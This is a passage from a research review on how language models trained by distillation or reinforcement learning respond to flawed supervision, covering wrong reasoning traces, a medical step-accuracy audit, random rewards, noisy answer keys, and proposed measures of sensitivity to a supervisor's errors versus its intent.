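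Excluding traces that don't parse and a few with other formal faults lowers the share of invalid traces among correct answers at 23 operations from 31.6 to 16 percent. Mistakes are also unusually likely to cancel here, because there are only 23 possible values and about 15 percent of the answers are 0. The increase in the share with the number of operations is more robust than its size at any given number. A second student scored 11 points lower on answers at 23 operations, yet had the same share of invalid traces among its correct answers. Doubling the training steps lowered that share only to 29 percent.

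### Training on wrong steps with right answers

Puduppully and colleagues also found that the students they had trained on jumbled traces and on traces from other problems wrote no valid traces. When asked how many bones a shark has, a student trained on traces from other problems wrote about canned peas and broth but gave the right answer, 11. The researchers didn't train on traces with false arithmetic or wrong inputs, so their results don't show whether a student learns those mistakes.

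*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* comes closer. The student models answered questions about a short text, and they were trained on traces that first named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact. In a second training set, both steps were wrong but the answer was still right. One test question asked who else employed a man while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the wrong steps, named the wrong type of question and quoted a job at an air force college in 1959, but correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, where he had worked from 1964 to 1975.

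The table compares students trained on correct steps with students trained on wrong ones. The first number in each cell is for correct steps.

| Student | Test | Question type right (%) | Answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 47.1 / 20.4 | 52.9 / 63.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO | 60.4 / 6.9 | 26.3 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI | 60.6 / 17.8 | 94.4 / 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 39.1 / 18.8 | 39.6 / 45.6 |
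| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 59.9 / 20.0 | 33.7 / 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 61.7 / 3.5 | 94.4 / 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 60.0 / 21.6 | 82.0 / 79.3 |

The students clearly learned to name the wrong type of question. Their answers got better in three cases and worse in four. Results for the second step were less consistent, because on MARCO the students trained on wrong facts quoted the right fact more often than the others.

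CoTemp QA and bAbI are weak tests of whether wrong steps hurt answers. Students trained on answers alone beat students trained on correct steps every time, so the answers hardly depended on the steps. The result does show that a student can learn errors in its steps that a test of final answers barely detects.

### The medical audit

The experiments described so far used damaged training traces or pushed the student beyond its training. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* examines an ordinary training recipe. The student, Qwen3-8B, trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical licensing questions, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers. The test set had 1,273 four-option questions.

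The student wrote 64 solutions to each question, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. The researchers took one solution per question and split it into steps by numbered line, or by paragraph if there were no numbered lines. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The researchers gave it the question, the options, the right answer and only the step being judged, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and judge only the medical facts. The error rate excludes uncertain steps.

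The researchers also used keywords to sort the steps by function. A step containing "rule out" or "less likely" counted as eliminating an option, and one containing "could be", "consider" or "differential" counted as proposing a hypothesis. A step with no keyword counted as a factual claim.

| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer correct | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
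| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Hypothesis steps judged wrong | 31.1% | 61.8% | – |
| Steps judged wrong, judge not shown the answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | – |
| Hypothesis steps judged wrong, judge not shown the answer | 33.2% | 43.3% | – |
| Steps judged wrong by a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

After training, the student wrote shorter solutions, with about 1,000 more wrong steps in total and 3,000 fewer correct ones. The error rate rose by 31 points for hypotheses and by 16 to 20 points for the other kinds of reasoning step.

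The judge had seen the right answer, which could have caused this. A doctor who considers a plausible diagnosis before rejecting it has made no mistake, but a judge that has seen the answer may mark that step as wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the audit on 500 questions without showing the judge the answer, and told it not to penalize a step just for considering an alternative. The overall rise was still 17 points, so seeing the answer didn't cause it. The rise for hypothesis steps shrank to 10 points and was not statistically significant in a question-by-question comparison (p = 0.071). The claim that errors in hypotheses doubled therefore depends largely on the judge seeing the answer.

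The same model judged both versions, so this check can't rule out mistakes by the judge. Two smaller models used as judges also found error rates about 8 points higher after training, but they left more than half of the steps unlabeled. Counting those steps as correct shrinks the rise to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other. The best independent evidence is a clinician's blinded review of 150 steps, which found a 13-point rise. The clinician also found far fewer errors in the teacher's steps than Kimi-K2.6 did. Training on these traces probably made the student's steps less accurate, but the size of the change is uncertain.

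By every judge's count, the student's error rate after training was well above its teacher's, so it didn't simply copy the teacher's errors. The researchers suggest that it learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to back up each claim. The results for other students fit this explanation. The error rate rose by 6 to 8 points for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Mistral-7B, which started with only 49 percent of answers correct, training improved both answers and steps. The researchers found no clear rise on school science questions, where the explanation is short and closely tied to the answer. On GSM8K word problems, the student's step errors rose from 6.7 to 11.3 percent with no change in accuracy, but the teacher's steps there were also worse than the untrained student's.

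The better answers came mostly from elicitation. Training changed the student's answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option was already the untrained student's second most common answer, so a small shift in votes was enough to make it the most common, without requiring better steps.

Even when the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent. When it answered wrongly both times, the share rose from 49.4 to 74.8 percent. So before training, about a fifth of the steps in these correct solutions were wrong, and about half of the steps in the wrong solutions were right. Chandra and colleagues also found right and wrong steps in both kinds of solution, in a much smaller sample of 40 traces.

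### Do wrong steps matter if the answer is right?

One can object that steps are only a means to an answer. Jumbling the first 10 percent of sentences in the training traces didn't lower the student's accuracy, so a trace can be useful without making full sense to a reader. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no sound reasoning internally. Answer accuracy is the right measure for a product that shows its users only the answer, as *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* accepts.

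The objection fails when people use the steps to decide whether to trust the answer. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis usually can't look up whether it is right, but she can check whether the reasons fit the patient. A false reason may also mislead her about the treatment even if the diagnosis is correct.

On grade-school problems with 23 operations, the student's answers were right 58 percent of the time overall, 94 percent when its trace was valid, and 32 percent when the trace was invalid. Checking the steps would therefore give a reader a much better idea of when to trust this student. But *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* found no statistically significant link between right steps and right answers in students trained on wrong steps. A reader who checked those steps would learn little about the answer and would reject many correct ones. Training on wrong steps can therefore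 make the steps useless as evidence while leaving the answers about as accurate as before.

Checking the steps is also difficult. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces with correct answers passed every check of form and arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare each step with the problem to find the mistake. In the medical experiment, steps with words such as "may" or "possibly" were about 24 points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after training. But the student used such words about as often after training, even though it made many more errors. Its confidence, measured by how much its 64 answers agreed, even became a better guide to whether its final answer was right.

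Developers who choose training traces by the student's final score may also end up with traces that people find hard to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. On a five-point scale, long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.3 for helping people understand the model's conclusion, while short traces built by rules scored 4.9. Yet students trained on the R1 traces were the most accurate in all but one case, and those trained on the rule-built traces were the least accurate. The ratings measure how clear people found the traces, and the study didn't test whether people could spot errors in them.

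Even if no person reads the student's traces, their wrong steps matter if a developer trains the next model on them. Filtering for correct answers would keep the medical student model's correct solutions, in which more than a third of the steps were judged wrong. Supervising the steps directly may help. Puduppully and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on school word problems in which people labeled errors in the solutions. Models supervised only on final answers got about as many answers wrong as models supervised on their steps, but they reached more of their correct answers through wrong steps.

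## Ignoring a supervisor's errors and ignoring its intent

A student that improves almost as much from wrong traces as from right ones may have discarded the errors, or it might have improved after almost any training. Math scores can't distinguish these explanations, because the student already knows how to do the task the supervisor is meant to teach.

Suppose a shop bills in whole dollars and rounds 50 cents down, so a bill of 12.50 becomes 12. Schools usually teach rounding up to 13, so a pretrained student model probably does that too. The shop's bookkeeper writes training traces that follow the shop's rule but sometimes contain multiplication errors. The table shows what a student might learn to write for four pens at 3 dollars each and an eraser at 50 cents.

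| | Follows the shop's rule | Ignores the shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the bookkeeper's slips | 4 × 3 = 13, and 13.50 becomes 13 | 4 × 3 = 13, and 13.50 becomes 14 |
| Discards the slips | 4 × 3 = 12, and 12.50 becomes 12 | 4 × 3 = 12, and 12.50 becomes 13 |

The shop needs the student in the lower left cell, but the student in the lower right would get full marks on a school arithmetic test.

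### Two sensitivities

A student's error sensitivity is how much its own errors change when the supervisor's errors change and the supervisor's aim stays the same. Its intent sensitivity is how much its behavior changes when the aim changes and the error rate stays the same. For the shop, they could be defined as

$$\text{error sensitivity} = \frac{\text{slips after flawed traces} - \text{slips after clean traces}}{\text{slips in the flawed traces}}$$

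$$\text{intent sensitivity} = \text{rounds down if taught to} - \text{rounds down if taught to round up}$$

where every term is a rate. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 20 percent of multiplications wrong, and the student gets 3 percent wrong after training on those traces and 1 percent after training on clean ones. Its error sensitivity is 0.1. If it rounds down 90 percent of the time when taught to, and 5 percent of the time when taught to round up, its intent sensitivity is 0.85. An ideal student would score 0 and 1, a perfect copier 1 and 1, and a student that training doesn't affect 0 and 0.

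Multiplication shows only how sensitive the student is to the supervisor's errors, because the correct product is the same for every supervisor and the student already had that standard before training. The rounding rule can also show sensitivity to the supervisor's intent, because the rule comes only from the supervisor and conflicts with the student's earlier habit.

### Rewards from a coin toss

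In reinforcement learning, researchers can test whether a student needs its supervisor by letting coin flips decide the rewards instead. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As usual, training favored attempts that earned more than the average for their question. Coin flips give no attempt an advantage on average, so one would expect no improvement. The student solved 49.4 percent of the 500 MATH problems before training, and it improved with every reward the researchers tried.

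| An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained student's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a common answer labeled as wrong | 24.1 |
| the coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced 74 percent of the gain from true rewards. When the supervisor rewarded wrong answers, the student still gave many more right ones after training. Shao and colleagues think training brought out reasoning the student had learned in pretraining.

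One such ability was working in Python code without running it. The untrained student did this in 65 percent of its answers, and these were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After training, it used code in more than 90 percent of its answers. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65 to 90 percent would have added only about 8 points, so it can't explain the whole gain.

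Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm favors whatever the student already does. The algorithm limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability, for example to within 20 percent of its old value. Below that range only rewards count, and above it only penalties do, so the probability tends to move back. A token that starts at 0.5 therefore stays roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so random rewards tend to push it up.

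Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that the limit makes the student's output less varied but provides no useful learning signal.

### Problems the student could recite

The result didn't carry over well to other models. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-answer rewards gave Llama and OLMo2 students little or no gain and sometimes lowered their scores. True rewards still helped the OLMo2 students a great deal. Within the Qwen family, smaller students gained less from random rewards, perhaps because they had less knowledge to bring out.

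The MATH problems may also have been in the student's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and asked them to continue.

| Model | Test | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the right answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
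| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A problem can't be solved with its end missing, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have been recalling many of these problems. Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions fit this. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which came out after the models' training data ended, every reward except the true one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

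Another part of the gain may come from format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH with the official chat template than without it. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning brought the model back to the score it already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most understated how well the untrained models could do. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than an untrained one that was tested properly. Shao and colleagues now caution in a revised abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

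To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The student improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which mostly disappeared on the 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, given for wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly destroyed its performance. The student's improvement therefore did depend on what the supervisor rewarded.

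This affects how to interpret the earlier wrong-trace experiments, many of which tested Qwen students on MATH. A student that remembers a solution can keep giving the right answer after training on wrong traces for other problems, and so appear to have filtered out the errors. The 2026 AIME results of Yu and colleagues avoid this problem.

### Random rewards as a probe

Recall can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards have also worked on newly generated problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in pretraining and trained them on synthetic word problems. Neither true nor random rewards helped the versions from early in pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the model started at 2.5 percent, and true rewards added an average of 79.5 points while random rewards added 4.3. After some further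 training on more task-focused text, the model started at 13.5 percent, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

The runs behind that last average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59 and 77.5 percent and account for most of the gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

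Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model can already almost do. They prove that if the rewards don't depend on the question, the answer or the training so far, changing the definition of a correct answer doesn't change the distribution of training runs. In this report's terms, a student trained on such rewards has zero intent sensitivity to them, but it can still become much better at arithmetic.

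The student got its task from the prompt instead. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The student started at 20.5 percent, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23 percent. So a student can ignore its rewards and still get the supervisor's intent elsewhere.

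The state of the student matters too. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on identical attempts with identical random rewards. On attempts written by the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. The number of rewarded errors can't explain this difference, because both versions trained on the same attempts. Chen and colleagues had argued that random rewards help accurate students because few of their attempts are wrong, so few errors are rewarded.

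Whether random rewards help may also depend on the choice of questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can improve a student on a narrow set of mathematics problems if it already tends to answer them correctly. On a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards made the student's output more random and weakened its abilities.

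### Answer keys full of mistakes

A wrong answer key differs from a random reward because it rewards the same wrong answer every time a question comes up. Shao and colleagues' reward for wrong answers was meant to be such a key, but *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that at least 16 percent of its answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the grader had missed some correct answers that were written differently.

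Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The student scored 9 points lower on MATH, 10 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than one trained with a clean answer key. It did no better than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A student trained with random whole numbers as the answer key scored 7 to 28 points lower than before training.

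The wrong key came from the student's own common mistakes, so the student could easily match it. During training, the student earned 149 percent more reward with this key than with the clean one. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens errors the student already makes. The trained student did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several. Training had made it more consistent but reduced the number of problems it could solve.

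Partial errors also lowered performance, by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When half of the answers were wrong, five improved training algorithms still trailed ordinary training on clean answers by 3 to 7 points.

An experiment in *Checking the Checkers* looks more favorable. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH even though the grader flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Without flips it reached 75.9 percent, so it kept 95 percent of the gain. With flips on half of the questions, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30 percent of the questions, so this tolerance also depends on the student.

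Zhu and Kang's most realistic test used mistakes made by people. They corrected errors in 372 of 600 questions from BIRD, a data set that pairs questions with database queries, and trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. The models trained on the original queries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters therefore didn't reliably discard human mistakes, at least when those mistakes determined its rewards.

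### Two shops with the same bills

A student that responds to its supervisor still has to work out which parts of the supervision are errors. Suppose two shops each give a student 100 bills ending in 50 cents, with 60 rounded down and 40 rounded up. The first shop's rule is to round down, and its bookkeeper gets 40 percent of the bills wrong. The second shop's rule is to round up, and its bookkeeper gets 60 percent wrong. The bills are identical, but the student should round down in the first shop and up in the second. A student that follows the majority is right only in the first shop, and one that keeps the school habit of rounding up is right only in the second.

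Li and Cai prove that the same thing can happen with linear students, even with unlimited unlabeled data. In their example, each question consists of three fair coins, *u*, *z* and *v*, that are each +1 or −1. The student can learn any combination of *u* and *z*, but it can't represent *v*. Two supervisors give the labels

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The target is ½*u* + *v* in one world and its negative, −½*u* − *v*, in the other. The table lists each mean squared error and the student's gain over its supervisor.

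| | Target ½*u* + *v* | Target −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

For example, the student of supervisor 1 learns 2*u* + *z*. If the target is ½*u* + *v*, the student's error is 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, and its mean squared error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

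The labels and the students are the same in both worlds, so comparing them can't show whether training on supervisor 1 helps. The right mixture of the two supervisors gives more weight to supervisor 1 in one world and to supervisor 2 in the other. The right mixture has an error of 2, the mixture for the wrong world has an error of 3, and equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds. Li and Cai prove that no method without clean labels can guarantee an error below 2.25 in both worlds.

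One reliable label would show which target is correct, because the two targets differ on every question. More generally, the number of clean labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. There are always fewer of these unresolved differences than supervisors. Similarly, one bill checked by the shop's owner, or a sentence stating the rule, would be enough for the student to learn how to round.

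### Changing the intent on purpose

Few experiments vary what the supervisor wants, and most of those do it in the prompt, without any training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts whose examples had flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative. A model that follows the examples should score below chance against the true labels. Large models followed the flipped labels, while small models kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites later work in which even hundreds of examples often failed to make smaller models switch.

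This suggests that stronger models have higher intent sensitivity. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found the opposite with a different test. The prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, so the right answer was 4. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families, the largest did no better than chance.

The tests differ in how clearly they convey the supervisor's wish. Flipped labels come with several consistent examples, while the new value of π appears once and contradicts a value the model has seen many times. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave ordinary words temporary new meanings and found more interference when the model had a stronger preference for the usual association, which supports the idea that familiar meanings get in the way. But a single instruction can be enough to override a familiar meaning. In *Lexical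 Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model was told that "letter" means "mouse" and had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray. The probability of "letter" rose from 0 to 59 percent, and that of "mouse" fell from 18 to 2 percent.

These results may not carry over to fine-tuning. An experiment by Burns and colleagues is closer to that setting. They flipped true labels to match a weak supervisor's error rate. In one case they flipped the labels of the examples a strong model was least sure of, and in another those it was most confidently right about. Student performance varied widely with the kind of flip, although the error rate was the same. The flips were meant as errors, but a label that contradicts a confident student looks the same whether the supervisor made a mistake or meant it.

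Methods without a supervisor show the problem most clearly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for getting labels from a model without using human labels. To test its limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing at this person's preferences. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that such methods tend to pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model. Adding a sycophancy feature to GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while adding a difference in punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5.

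### When a student should override its supervisor

If the student already understands the task, the developer wants to elicit that understanding. A bookkeeper who writes 4 × 3 = 13 wants the right product, not a copy of the mistake. So does a person who supervises a model on problems that the person can't solve. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that good pretraining lets a student overcome its supervisor's systematic bias. A student with a poor start never beat its supervisor, while one with a good start quickly did and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's errors.

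The same mechanism could also override a supervisor's unusual wish. The shop's rule looks like a systematic bias to a student that rounds halves up, just as a dropped minus sign does. If the student's habit is strong enough and training is too short to change it, the student would discard both the rule and the error. Tang and Yang's results with reverse KL suggest the same, since students failed to learn new facts to which they assigned very low probability, and a supervisor's private rule is a new fact to the student.

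Pass-or-fail rewards have a related weakness, because they can only strengthen behavior the student already shows. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5 percent of the time at first and eventually learned to do so, but Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned. Similarly, a student that never rounds down would earn nothing from a grader that accepts only bills rounded down, so it could never learn that the shop wants them rounded that way. Rewards that give partial credit can get around this problem.

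This problem is more serious the more often a supervisor wants something unfamiliar to the model. Much of what people want from a model, such as correct sums, clear prose or a certain persona, was already in its pretraining data, and weak supervision may be enough to select it, as in the persona experiment by Somerstep and colleagues. Weak supervision can't select a rule that the student never follows on its own.

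### Measuring both on one student

Researchers could turn the shop example into a simple experiment. They would generate bills with a program and write traces under two rules, rounding halves down or up. For each rule, they would make a set without errors, a set with random errors in 20 percent of the multiplications, and a set with one consistent error, such as always counting the last item twice. They would train several sizes of one model family on each of the six sets and test them on new bills before and at several points during training.

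Accuracy alone would hide the result that matters. The table shows invented scores for three students trained on the random slips.

| Student | Error sensitivity | Intent sensitivity | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.90 | 88% |
| Large, version A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 98% |
| Large, version B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 98% |

Version A has learned the rule without the errors, while version B has mostly kept its earlier behavior. If sensitivity to errors fell with model size but sensitivity to intent didn't, stronger students would be better at distinguishing the supervisor's errors from its intent. If both fell together, stronger students would only be harder to influence.

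A student may ignore the rounding rule because it can't learn new rules or because what it already knows gets in the way. Teaching it a second rule that conflicts with no existing habit, such as marking every bill over 20 dollars with a K, would show which. The set with the consistent slip is the hardest test, because nothing in its traces shows that counting the last item twice is a mistake rather than a rule the shop wants. The researchers could then add 1, 5 or 20 bills checked by the owner and measure how many the student needs to drop the slip while keeping the rounding.
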